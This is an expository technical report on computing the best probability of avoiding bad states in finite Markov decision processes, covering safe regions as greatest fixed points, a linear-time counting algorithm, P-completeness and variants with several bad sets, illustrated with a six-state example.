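# Computing the best probability of avoiding bad states in a finite Markov decision process

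## What problem is being solved, and on what model?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state. In each state an agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. Some states may be bad, such as a crash, a collision or a buffer overflow. The safety problem is to find, for every starting state, the highest probability with which the agent can avoid the bad states forever. For a finite model with known probabilities, this number always exists, and well-understood algorithms compute it.

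*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses Frozen Lake, a standard toy case, as its motivating example. A robot crosses a slippery grid towards a target and cannot get out of a hole if it falls in. When it tries to move right, it goes right with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. In one cell just above a hole, the robot does better to step up and come back until a slip carries it to the right than to try moving right. This takes longer, but the robot is certain to avoid that hole.

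This problem arises in three fields. In the verification of probabilistic systems such as network protocols, the choices in the model often aren't made by any particular agent. They may represent an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, or parts of a design that are still open, according to Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. In control engineering, a controller makes the choices, and the engineer wants to know how safe the best controller can be. The newest field is safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by interacting with its environment. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, name the lack of clear safety guarantees as a key concern that keeps such agents out of use in various domains. They study shields, components that block or replace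 an agent's unsafe actions, which requires a measure of how safe each action is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rates an action by the highest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps after it.

### The model

An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a function P. For each state s and each action a available in s, P gives a probability distribution over next states, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. This probability depends only on s and a, not on how the process reached s. Every state has at least one available action, so a run can always continue.

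The support of an action is the set of next states it leads to with positive probability. When the robot moves right on open ice, the support consists of the cells to its right, above it and below it. The support does not include the probabilities of reaching these cells.

The following MDP has six states, one of which, B, is bad.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 (1) |
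| 2 | a | 1 (0.5), 2 (0.5) |
| 2 | c | 3 (1) |
| 3 | a | 1 (0.8), B (0.2) |
| 3 | b | 4 (1) |
| 4 | a | 2 (0.45), 3 (0.45), B (0.1) |
| 4 | b | 1 (0.5), 5 (0.5) |
| 5 | a | 5 (0.5), B (0.5) |
| B | (only one) | B (1) |

The agent has a choice of actions in states 2, 3 and 4. States 1 and 5 have one action each, and nothing more can happen in B.

A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler, adversary or controller, is a rule for choosing the next action. It may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may choose at random. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never chooses at random. For example, "take a in state 2, b in state 3 and a in state 4" is both. "Take b on the first visit to state 3 and a on every later visit" needs memory.

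### From a policy to a probability

An MDP alone does not assign a probability to any run that involves a choice, because it does not specify how likely the agent is to take each action. Fixing a policy and a starting state supplies the missing probabilities and turns the process into a Markov chain. If the policy uses memory, the states of this chain are whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them even when the MDP is small.

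The probability of a finite path is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. If the agent always takes b in state 3 and a in state 4, the policy's factors are all 1, and the path 3, 4, 3, 4, B has probability 1 × 0.45 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.045.

Avoiding the bad states forever is a property of infinite runs, and a single infinite run usually has probability zero, so we assign probabilities to sets of runs. The cylinder set of a finite path contains all the infinite runs that begin with that path, and its probability is the probability of the path. A standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities uniquely to every set that can be built from cylinder sets using complements and countable unions.

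"The run enters a bad state" is an event of this kind. A run enters a bad state exactly when it begins with a finite path that ends at its first bad state. There are countably many such paths, and no run begins with two of them, so their cylinder sets do not overlap. The probability of ever entering a bad state is therefore the sum of the probabilities of these paths.

### The safety value

Write Bad for the set of bad states. For a policy σ and a starting state s, let Reach(σ, s) be the probability that the run enters Bad at some time, counting the start itself, and let Avoid(σ, s) be the probability that it never does. The safety value of s is the best the agent can do:

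Val(s) = the maximum of Avoid(σ, s) over all policies σ.

This is how Busatto-Gaston and colleagues define it. A bad state has value 0.

In a finite MDP, some memoryless, deterministic policy always attains the best probability of avoiding the bad states. This needs proof because there are infinitely many policies, and their probabilities could otherwise approach a limit that no policy attains. Forejt and colleagues build their algorithms on this fact. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for games against an opponent. If the player who wants safety has finitely many actions, a single memoryless policy is optimal for safety from every state.

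The six-state example has two actions in each of three states, which gives only eight memoryless deterministic policies, few enough to check by hand. Checking every policy soon becomes impractical as the model grows, since two actions in each of 30 states give more than a billion such policies.

The safety value has a twin. A run either enters Bad or it does not, so Avoid(σ, s) = 1 − Reach(σ, s) for every policy. Subtracting from one reverses the order of numbers, and so the policy with the largest probability of avoiding Bad is the policy with the smallest probability of reaching it:

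Val(s) = the maximum of 1 − Reach(σ, s) = 1 − the minimum of Reach(σ, s).

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise observes that a policy maximises avoidance if and only if it minimises reachability. This is very useful in practice because reachability is the best-studied problem on MDPs, and any program that computes the lowest probability of reaching a set of states also computes the safety value.

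Under the policy that picks a in every state, a run from state 3 goes to B on the first step with probability 0.2. Otherwise it goes to state 1 and then moves only between states 1 and 2. So Reach is 0.2 and Avoid is 0.8. Another policy may do better, so Val(3) is at least 0.8, and the lowest probability of reaching B from state 3 is at most 0.2.

The safety value uses the minimum probability of reaching the bad states because it describes an agent who chooses well. Verification often needs the maximum instead. For example, *PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) checks whether the highest probability of reaching the bad states is at most some threshold. Katoen (2018) explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that if this maximum is small, the system is safe with high probability whatever choices are made. The maximum is therefore suitable when nobody controls the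 choices. In the example, the minimum from state 1 is zero and the maximum is one. The policy that always takes a never reaches B. A policy that takes c in state 2 and a in state 3 goes round the loop 1, 2, 3, with a 0.2 probability of reaching B on each lap. It survives k laps with probability 0.8 to the power k, which tends to zero, so it reaches B with probability one.

Avoiding Bad is the complement of the event of reaching Bad. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that never reaching a set is a different event from reaching some state outside it. For example, a run that starts in state 3 has visited a state outside Bad at the outset, but it may still end in B.

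### Why the bad states can be absorbing

A state is absorbing if every action in it leads back to it with probability one. B in the example is absorbing, and so are the holes in Frozen Lake. Real systems can often recover from a failure. In the running example of Forejt and colleagues, a system tries to complete a task, and a risky procedure fails half the time. After a failure, a reset action leads back to the start.

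Transitions out of bad states do not affect the safety value. Suppose we replace all the actions in each bad state with a single self-loop. Reach(σ, s) is a sum over finite paths that end at their first bad state, and every step of such a path starts outside Bad, where nothing has changed. The path therefore has the same probability in both models, as long as the policy makes the same choices until Bad is reached. Later choices do not affect Reach(σ, s). Every policy on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other with the same probability of reaching Bad, so the best probabilities are equal. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) uses this argument for MDPs with a counter, and *J-P* (2024) gets the same effect by sending every transition out of a target state to one new sink.

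The change is harmless only for questions about the first entry into Bad. In the example with the reset, an agent that always takes the risky procedure and resets after each failure eventually completes the task with probability 1, but without the reset this probability falls to 0.5. The probability that a failure ever occurs is 0.5 in both cases.

Once the bad states are absorbing, they are all equivalent for safety, so we can merge them into a single state. The example therefore needs only one bad state, B.

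### Two questions of different kinds

Finding the safety value splits into two tasks. The first is to find the states whose value is exactly one, which form the safe region. The second is to find the value of every other state.

Whether a value is exactly one depends only on the supports. Reach(σ, s) is a sum of nonnegative path probabilities, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Each term is a product of probabilities, which is positive whenever all its factors are. A policy therefore avoids Bad with probability one exactly when no finite path it allows leads into Bad. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) uses the same principle for a more complicated goal and removes the probabilities from the model. This leaves a graph with two kinds of vertices, those where the agent chooses and those where chance does. One can find the safe region of this graph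 by repeatedly collecting predecessors, without any arithmetic.

If action a in state 3 led to B with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, the policy that always takes a would avoid B from state 3 with probability 0.999 instead of 0.8, which is still less than 1.

Outside the safe region, the transition probabilities matter. The value of action b in state 3 depends on the value of state 4, and the value of action a in state 4 depends on the value of state 3. Neither state's value can be computed before the other's, so the second task requires solving equations or using successive approximation.

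Three quantities measure how hard an instance is:

- n is the number of states.
- m is the number of triples (state, action, possible next state), which is the number of entries in the last column of the table.
- p is the smallest positive probability in the model.

In the example, n = 6, m = 15 and p = 0.1. Every state has at least one action, and every action has at least one possible next state, so m is at least n. Usually, m is a better measure than n of how much a computer has to read.

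Work on graph algorithms measures the size of the model slightly differently. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018), for instance, uses n and m for the numbers of vertices and edges in the graph with two kinds of vertices. Drawing the example in that form adds a chance vertex for each of its nine state-action pairs, which gives 15 vertices and 24 edges. Each pair adds one edge, and there are at most m pairs in this report's notation, so the number of edges is between this report's m and 2m. A running time proportional to the number of edges is therefore also proportional to this report's m.

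The smallest probability p matters for the numerical task, but it doesn't affect which states are safe. Under a deterministic policy, a possible path of k steps has probability at least p^k, and when p is tiny, the process can take a very long time to reach a bad state.

In the six-state example, the problem is to find the states from which an agent can avoid B with probability one, and the best probability of avoiding B from each of the others. State 3 is the least obvious case. Action a has a 0.2 chance of leading straight to B and otherwise leads to state 1. Action b leads to state 4 with no immediate risk. In state 4, action a has only a 0.1 chance of leading straight to B, but nearly half the time it returns the agent to state 3. Action b in state 4 avoids B on that step, but half the time it leads to state 5, where every step has an even chance of ending in B. Solving for state 3 means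 determining whether the agent can improve on action a's 0.8 probability of avoiding B by going through state 4, and if so, by how much.

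## From which states can the bad set be avoided with probability one?

A state is safe if the agent can avoid Bad from it with probability one. This requires the state to be outside Bad and to have an action that can lead only to safe states. Because this condition is circular, the standard method starts by assuming that every state outside Bad is safe, then removes each state where every action could lead to a state not in the current safe set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the method repeats the check until it finds no more states to remove.

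### Two kinds of predecessor

The controllable predecessor of a set X is the set of states from which the agent can make sure that the next state lies in X:

CPre(X) = the states in which some action has its whole support inside X.

In the example, CPre({1, 5}) = {4}, because action b in state 4 leads only to state 1 or state 5. State 2 does not qualify because its action a can lead to state 1 but can also leave the agent in state 2, which is not in the set.

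The unavoidable predecessor of a set Y is the set of states from which the agent cannot rule out that the next state lies in Y:

UPre(Y) = the states in which every action has at least one possible outcome in Y.

For example, UPre({5, B}) = {4, 5, B}. State 4 is included because both of its actions can lead into {5, B}, action a to B and action b to state 5. State 3 is excluded because its action b leads only to state 4.

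The two operations are complementary. A state lies outside CPre(X) exactly when none of its actions has its whole support inside X. This means that every action has some outcome outside X, which is the condition for belonging to UPre of the complement of X. So, writing S \ X for the states not in X,

S \ CPre(X) = UPre(S \ X).

Both operations are also monotone, so adding states to the input set never removes states from the output. If an action's support fits inside X, it also fits inside any set that contains X, and if every action can lead into Y, then every action can lead into any set that contains Y. Most of what follows relies on this property.

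### Shrinking from above or growing from below

The shrinking form of the construction starts with all the states outside Bad and keeps only those with an action that stays inside the current set:

X₀ = S \ Bad, and Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∩ CPre(Xₖ).

The growing form starts with the bad states and adds every state that cannot rule out entering the current set:

Y₀ = Bad, and Yₖ₊₁ = Yₖ ∪ UPre(Yₖ).

Both forms stop at the first round that changes nothing. They perform the same computation, since Yₖ is the complement of Xₖ in every round. This is true at the start, and if it is true in round k, the states the shrinking form removes from Xₖ are exactly those the growing form adds to Yₖ.

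Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use the growing form but apply UPre repeatedly without taking the union. This works because their bad states are absorbing, so every bad state belongs to UPre(Bad), and by monotonicity each set contains the previous one. If a bad state had an action that led only to harmless states, UPre(Bad) could omit that state, and the union would be needed to keep it in the set.

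On the six-state example, the shrinking form runs as follows.

| Round | State removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 5 | Its only action can lead to B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | a can lead to B, b can lead to 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | a can lead to B, b leads to 4 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | none | 1 leads to 2, and a in 2 leads to 1 or 2 | 1, 2 |

In the growing form, states 5, 4 and 3 join B in rounds 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and states 1 and 2 remain outside. A state's rank is the round in which it joins, and bad states have rank 0.

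The set Xₖ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee to stay out of Bad for k steps, so from a state of rank i it can guarantee i − 1 steps but not i. In state 3, for instance, the agent can play b twice, moving to state 4 and then to state 1 or state 5 with no risk of entering Bad. If it lands in state 5, the third step may lead to B.

Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the construction needs at most n rounds, including the last. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019) gives the same bound for games in which an opponent moves at the same time as the agent. In these games, a round keeps a state if the agent has a move there that stays inside the current set whatever the opponent does. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one move. Retesting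 every state in every round repeats a lot of work, and a version that tracks what has changed runs in time proportional to m.

### Why the result is the greatest fixed point

A set Z of states is invariant if it contains no bad state and each of its states has an action whose support lies inside Z. In symbols, these conditions are Z ∩ Bad = ∅ and Z ⊆ CPre(Z). An agent in an invariant set can stay there forever.

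Let W be the set on which the shrinking form stops. W is invariant because it contains no bad states and every state in it had a suitable action in the last round. W also contains every other invariant set Z. Z lies inside X₀ because it has no bad states. If Z lies inside Xₖ, then monotonicity gives Z ⊆ CPre(Z) ⊆ CPre(Xₖ), so Z also lies inside Xₖ₊₁. By induction, Z lies inside every Xₖ, and therefore inside W.

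Equivalently, W is the greatest fixed point of the operation that takes a set X to CPre(X) \ Bad, the non-bad states with an action that leads only into X. A fixed point is a set that this operation leaves unchanged. The operation keeps all of W because W is invariant. It adds nothing to W, because a non-bad state outside W with an action leading only into W could be added to W to form a larger invariant set, and W is already the largest. Every other fixed point is also invariant, so it lies inside W.

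A largest invariant set also exists for a simpler reason. Any union of invariant sets is invariant, since each state can keep the action it already had, so the union of all invariant sets is the largest one. More generally, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone operation on the subsets of a set has a unique greatest fixed point and a unique least one. Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, use this theorem and note that on n states, applying the operation at most n times reaches the greatest fixed point from the full set of states and the least from the empty set.

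The least fixed point is empty in every MDP, so it can't be used to find the safe states. Every action has at least one possible outcome, so no action has its support inside the empty set, and CPre(∅) = ∅. An iteration that starts from the empty set therefore stays there and classes no state as safe. In the example, the operation has exactly two fixed points, ∅ and {1, 2}, and the second is the set of safe states.

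Starting from the empty set means accepting a state as safe only after showing that its successors are safe. But state 1 is safe because state 2 is, and state 2 is safe because states 1 and 2 are, so neither can be accepted first. Starting from above allows this circular reasoning, which is valid here because an agent that moves between states 1 and 2 forever avoids B.

By contrast, a state is dangerous only if a finite chain of possible steps leads from it to Bad. The growing form therefore starts from Bad and computes a least fixed point. If it started from the set of all states, it would stay there, and every state would count as dangerous.

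### Why the construction is correct

It remains to show that W is the safe region, that is, that Val(s) = 1 exactly when s is in W. The proof follows a lemma of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues and treats the states inside and outside W separately.

Suppose that s lies in W. For each state in W, choose one action whose support lies in W, and let the agent always take that action there. This policy is memoryless and deterministic. The run starts in W, and every step keeps it in W. Since W contains no bad states, the policy avoids Bad on every run, so Val(s) = 1. In the example, this policy takes action a in states 1 and 2.

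Now suppose that s lies outside W, and let i be its rank. Then under every policy, however much memory or randomness it uses, there is a path of at most i steps from s to Bad with positive probability. If i = 0, the state is already bad. If i is at least 1, s joined in round i because every action in s has a possible outcome of lower rank. The policy must give some action a positive probability, so the run has a positive probability of moving to a state of lower rank. The same argument applies from there, even if the policy's later choices depend on the first step. The rank falls at every step, so the path reaches Bad after at most i steps. Its probability is a finite product of positive numbers and is therefore positive.

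The path to B depends on the policy. If the agent takes a in state 3, it goes straight to B with probability 0.2. If it takes b in state 3 and a in state 4, the path 3, 4, B has probability 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If it takes b in both states, the path 3, 4, 5, B has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that chooses between these actions at random also reaches B with positive probability.

So every policy has a positive probability of failure from s. A finite MDP always has a policy that achieves the best probability of avoidance, so Val(s) < 1. The rank and the smallest transition probability p also give an explicit lower bound on the probability of failure.

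### Probability one and certainty

The policy in the first half of the proof avoids Bad on every run it allows, where a run is allowed if each of its finite prefixes has positive probability. The problem only requires avoiding Bad with probability one, which is in general a weaker condition because an event of probability one may exclude some allowed runs. For safety, the two conditions are equivalent, because any allowed run that enters Bad has a finite prefix that reaches Bad with positive probability.

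The equivalence fails for reaching a target. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it comes up heads. Heads eventually comes up with probability one, but not on the run in which every toss is tails. That run has probability zero, the limit of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The difference is that a run that violates safety does so at a definite step, whereas heads can still come up after any finite number of tails.

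In state 2 of the example, action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to state 2. An agent that keeps taking a reaches state 1 with probability one, but is not guaranteed to reach it, because staying in state 2 forever is possible even though it has probability zero.

There are three standards of success. An agent wins surely from a state if some policy succeeds on every run it allows. It wins almost surely if some policy succeeds with probability one, and limit-surely if it can get the probability as close to one as it likes, perhaps with a different policy for each level of precision. Doyen and van den Bogaard recall that for safety in MDPs, the agent can win from the same states under all three standards. For reachability, only the almost-sure and limit-sure standards coincide.

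As a result, almost-sure reachability needs a more complicated construction. Doyen and van den Bogaard express it with two nested fixed points, using the set

APre(Y, X) = the states in which some action has its whole support inside Y and at least one possible outcome in X.

Such an action enters X with positive probability and stays in Y with probability one. The inner loop starts with X empty, adds the target, and then repeatedly adds the states that have such an action. The outer loop starts with all states in Y and removes those that the inner loop could not add to X. The inner loop then restarts with the smaller Y.

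For the target state 1 in the example, the first pass collects states 1, 2, 3 and 4 and discards 5 and B. In the second pass, neither action in state 4 is still acceptable, because a can lead to B and b can lead to 5. In state 3, a can also lead to B, and b leads only to state 4, from which the agent can no longer make progress. The second pass therefore discards states 3 and 4. States 1 and 2 remain, and a third pass removes neither. If the agent had to reach state 1 on every run, only state 1 would qualify. The safety construction needs no inner loop because the agent doesn't have to make progress towards a target.

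### Only the supports matter

CPre and UPre use only the supports of the actions, so the safe region does not depend on the sizes of the probabilities. We can therefore replace chance with an opponent who sees everything the agent does, wants the run to enter Bad, and picks any outcome in the support of the agent's action. By the same proof, the agent can defeat this opponent from exactly the states in W, so the safe region is a worst-case notion even though we defined it using probability. Almost-sure reachability in a finite MDP also depends only on the supports, as the definition of APre shows. However, we cannot replace chance with an opponent there, because an opponent who controlled the coin could choose tails every time.

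Changing a probability from zero to a positive number, however small, can change the safe region. Suppose that action a in state 2 also led to state 3 with probability one in a billion. Rounds 1 to 3 would run as before. Round 4 would remove state 2 because both of its actions could lead to state 3, and round 5 would remove state 1 because its only action leads to state 2, leaving the safe region empty.

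The safety value of states 1 and 2 would then fall from one to zero. In the modified model, the run has at least some fixed positive chance of entering B within any five steps, whatever the agent does. Because the run continues forever, it eventually enters B with probability one. The safety value counts entry into B at any time, even though it might take billions of steps. Deciding whether an outcome is impossible or just very unlikely is therefore the most important choice in building the model.

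### Where the construction comes from

The idea goes back at least to early 1970s control theory. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied how feedback can guarantee that a system stays in a specified region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem from a finite period to an infinite one. In this model, the next state depends on the current state, the controller's choice and an unknown disturbance. For a set Z, Bertsekas defined R(Z) as the states in Z where some control keeps the next state in Z for every possible disturbance. If we treat an action's possible outcomes as disturbances, R(Z) is Z ∩ CPre(Z), which is one round of the shrinking form.

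Bertsekas proved that a controller can keep the system in X from every starting point in X if and only if R(X) = X. If this condition fails, the states from which the controller can still keep the system in X form the largest subset of X that satisfies it. Bertsekas also pointed out that the problem requires knowing only which values the disturbance can take, not their probabilities.

The paper also covers infinite state spaces, where this construction can fail. Applying R repeatedly gives the states from which the controller can keep the system in X for one step, two steps and so on. A state may belong to all of these sets even if no controller starting from that state can keep the system in X forever. Suppose the controller first chooses any whole number k, and a countdown from k then ends in a bad state. The starting state belongs to every set because k can be arbitrarily large, but every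 choice of k leads to a bad state. Bertsekas showed that a compactness condition rules this out, and that finite sets of states and controls always satisfy it. For them, the iteration reaches the right answer in finitely many steps.

Ramadge and Wonham arrived at a similar construction for discrete event systems, such as factories and communication networks. A supervisor can block some events but not others, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. Their paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* describes the permitted behaviour as a set of event sequences, called a language, and reduces the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the permitted one. A language is controllable if the system can never leave it through an event that the supervisor cannot block. A controllable language is thus the counterpart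 of an invariant set. Their paper *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* characterises the largest controllable language inside the permitted one as the greatest fixed point of a monotone operator. When finite automata describe the languages, a finite iteration that starts from the permitted language computes this fixed point.

Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. It must keep the two animals out of the same room while leaving them as much freedom as possible. They must also always be able to return to their starting rooms, a condition that goes beyond safety. The supervisor lets either animal leave its room first and then shuts the other one in. The survey explains that a least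 restrictive solution exists because the union of controllable languages is controllable, which corresponds to the union argument for invariant sets. Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck (2020) make the connection with games explicit by treating supervisory control as a two-player game and characterising the winning states with a fixed point.

In computer science, the motivation came from randomised algorithms. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis observed in 1995 that randomisation can make algorithms faster and allow them to solve some problems in distributed computing that no deterministic algorithm can. It also makes algorithms harder to verify, because its effects are sometimes counterintuitive. Luca de Alfaro's 1997 thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, developed the theory of end components for such systems. An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions, in which the process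 can stay forever and reach every state from every other. If it contains no bad state, it is an invariant set, so it lies inside the safe region. In the example, states 1 and 2 with action a form an end component, which is the whole safe region.

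## How much computation does the safe region take?

The construction takes at most n rounds and reads m triples in each, so it reads at most n·m triples in total. On some models, plain iteration reads this many triples, up to a constant factor.

Plain iteration reads about 10.5 million triples before it stops on the following model, which has n = 2,001 and m = 11,001. A chain of 1,000 states leads to B, and each chain state has one action, which leads to the next state or, from the last state, to B. A separate block contains 1,000 safe states, each with one action that has ten possible outcomes, all inside the block. Each round removes only the remaining chain state nearest to B, but it also retests every block state, which requires reading all ten outcomes of that state's action to confirm that it is safe.

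Removing each state as soon as it fails the test, instead of at the end of the pass, doesn't always reduce the number of passes. The program clears the chain in one pass if it tests the chain states in order, starting next to B, but it still removes only one state per pass if it tests them in the opposite order.

### Counting usable actions

A state can become unsafe only when one of its possible successors does, but plain iteration rechecks states even when their successors have not changed. A faster algorithm stores, for each state t, a list of the actions that can lead to t, and counts the usable actions each state has left. When t leaves the set, the algorithm deletes every action on t's list, and any state whose count falls to zero leaves the set too.

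```
for every state s:
    count[s] := number of actions in s
    into[s] := empty list
for every triple (s, a, t):
    add (s, a) to into[t]
remove every bad state and put it in the queue

while the queue contains a state:
    take the first state t out of the queue
    for every (s, a) in into[t]:
        if s and (s, a) both remain:
            delete (s, a)
            count[s] := count[s] − 1
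            if count[s] = 0:
                remove s and put it at the end of the queue

return the remaining states and their remaining actions
```

In the six-state example, states 2, 3 and 4 start with a count of 2, and states 1 and 5 with a count of 1. The main loop then runs as follows.

| State from the queue | Actions that can lead to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3a, 4a, 5a, B's own action | Deletes 3a, 4a and 5a, so state 5 has no action left |
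| 5 | 4b, 5a | Deletes 4b, so state 4 has no action left |
| 4 | 3b | Deletes 3b, so state 3 has no action left |
| 3 | 2c, 4a | Deletes 2c, but state 2 still has action a |

The queue is now empty, and the surviving actions are 1a and 2a. The four lists contain 9 of the 15 triples. The other six lead to state 1 or state 2, which never enter the queue, so the main loop never processes them.

Each triple appears on one list, and each state enters the queue at most once, so the main loop handles each triple at most once. Building the lists also reads each triple once, so the running time is proportional to m. On the model with the chain and the block, the algorithm reads 11,001 triples to build the lists and 1,001 of them again in the main loop. In general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because any triple it left unread might lead to B.

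The algorithm returns the same set W as before. When it stops, every remaining state has a remaining action whose outcomes are all in the set, because the algorithm deletes any action that can lead to a removed state. The remaining states therefore form an invariant set. The same induction as for the plain construction shows that no removed state can belong to an invariant set. Because the queue is first in, first out, the algorithm can also record ranks with no extra work. If processing t deletes the last action of s, the rank of s is one more than the rank of t.

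*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of removed states the random attractor of Bad and describes the linear bound as well known. The same bound holds for games against an opponent. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) credits the bound for games to work by Beeri and Immerman from 1980 and 1981.

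### Why many processors may not help

Many processors can share the work of a single round, since the tests for different states are independent. But the rounds must run one after another, and there can be almost as many rounds as states. There is strong evidence that no method avoids this on every model.

Deciding whether a state is safe is P-complete, which is evidence that the safe region cannot always be found quickly in parallel. A problem is P-complete if it is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and every other problem in P can be translated into it with very little computation. If polynomially many processors could always find the safe region in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log n, every problem in P would have an equally fast parallel algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P have no such algorithm, though nobody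 has proved it.

A standard P-complete problem is Horn satisfiability. Its input is a list of rules of the form "if these facts all hold, then this fact holds", where some rules have no conditions. The question is whether the rules are compatible with the denial of a particular fact, which is the case when they do not imply it. The safe region is easy to describe in this form:

- Every bad state is dangerous.
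- If t is dangerous and action a in s can lead to t, then a is unusable in s.
- If every action in s is unusable, then s is dangerous.

A state is safe if these rules do not imply that it is dangerous. The counter algorithm derives the consequences of the rules one by one, as a linear-time algorithm for Horn satisfiability does.

P-completeness requires the opposite translation, from any list of rules to an MDP. The MDP has one state for every rule and one for every fact. In a rule's state, the agent has one action per condition, leading to that condition's state. A fact's state has a single action, which can lead to the state of any rule that concludes the fact. The state of a rule without conditions is bad, and the state of a fact that no rule concludes gets a self-loop. A rule's state is dangerous when the states of all its conditions are, and a fact's state is dangerous when the state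 of at least one rule that concludes it is. So a fact's state is safe exactly when the rules do not imply the fact.

Alternating graph reachability, another standard P-complete problem, is even closer to computing the safe region. The problem is to decide whether one player can force a token to a target on a graph whose vertices are divided between two players. If that player's moves are the random outcomes and the target is Bad, the vertices from which the player wins are the states outside the safe region.

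The difficulty arises only when a model has both choice and chance. If every state has only one action, the dangerous states are those with a path to Bad. If every action has only one outcome, the safe states are those with a path to a cycle, where neither the path nor the cycle touches Bad. Fast parallel algorithms can find these paths, even in the 1,000-state chain. P-completeness also concerns only the worst case. If all the ranks in a model are small, plain iteration finishes in a few rounds, and each round can be split effectively among many processors.

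### Reaching a target costs more

Almost-sure reachability needed two nested loops. Each pass through the outer loop takes linear time, but the number of passes can grow with the number of states, because discarding some states can cut others off from the target, and the algorithm detects this only on the next pass.

Faster algorithms first find the maximal end components, which are the end components that no larger one contains. Inside an end component, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, so either all its states can reach the target almost surely or none can. Chatterjee and colleagues merge each maximal end component into a single state and prove that one pass is then enough. The pass must also discard any state outside the target where the agent's only alternative to a discarded state is to loop in place, because looping is safe but never reaches the target.

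With state 1 of the example as the target, states 1 and 2 merge into one. States 5 and B have no path to the merged state, so the pass discards them. The same pass then discards states 4 and 3, which the nested loops discarded only in their second pass, leaving only the merged state.

Finding the maximal end components takes the most computation. Chatterjee and colleagues, citing earlier work, give the running time as O(min(N², m^1.5)), where N is the number of vertices in the graph with separate vertices for the agent and for chance. If m is a million, m^1.5 is a thousand times m. The 2018 planning paper gives m·N^(2/3), which is never smaller than the first bound because it is a weighted geometric mean of N² and m^1.5.

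According to the planning paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, reaching a target takes linear time in games but has no known linear-time algorithm in MDPs. Games are easier here because the agent must make definite progress against an opponent, so the counter algorithm works with the two players' roles exchanged. In an MDP, the agent may also keep trying until it succeeds, and the algorithm must find the states where retrying works.

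### Several bad sets

A model may have several bad sets B₁, …, Bₖ, such as the states where a robot hits a wall and those where its battery is flat. "Avoid the bad sets" can then mean different things, and the amount of computation depends heavily on which meaning we choose.

To avoid all k sets, the agent must avoid their union, which is a single bad set. Computing the safe region then takes O(m + b) time, where b is the total number of entries in all the sets.

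We can instead ask whether, among k sets, there is one that the agent can avoid with probability one. The obvious method runs the counter algorithm once for each set, which takes O(k·m) time.

The weakest demand is that every run avoids at least one set, where chance may influence which one. In the example, with the sets {1, 2} and {5, B}, an agent that starts in state 4 can meet this demand by picking b in state 4 and a in states 1 and 2. The run then either goes to state 1 and stays in {1, 2}, avoiding {5, B}, or goes to state 5 and stays in {5, B}, avoiding {1, 2}. But the agent cannot avoid either set with probability one, because each action in state 4 can lead into {1, 2} and can also lead into {5, B}.

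For this demand, we can't make the bad sets absorbing, since a run may enter one set and continue. We can instead record which sets the run has visited and treat the run as bad only once it has visited all k. This multiplies the number of states by up to 2ᵏ, or about a million for k = 20. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. The proof again replaces chance with an opponent. If the opponent can force the run through all k sets, it can do so in finitely many steps, and the same choices occur by chance with positive probability.

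### Can anything beat k runs of the algorithm?

Chatterjee and colleagues prove two conditional lower bounds for the question of whether at least one of the sets can be avoided. Each shows that a much faster algorithm for this question would solve a well-studied problem faster than any known method.

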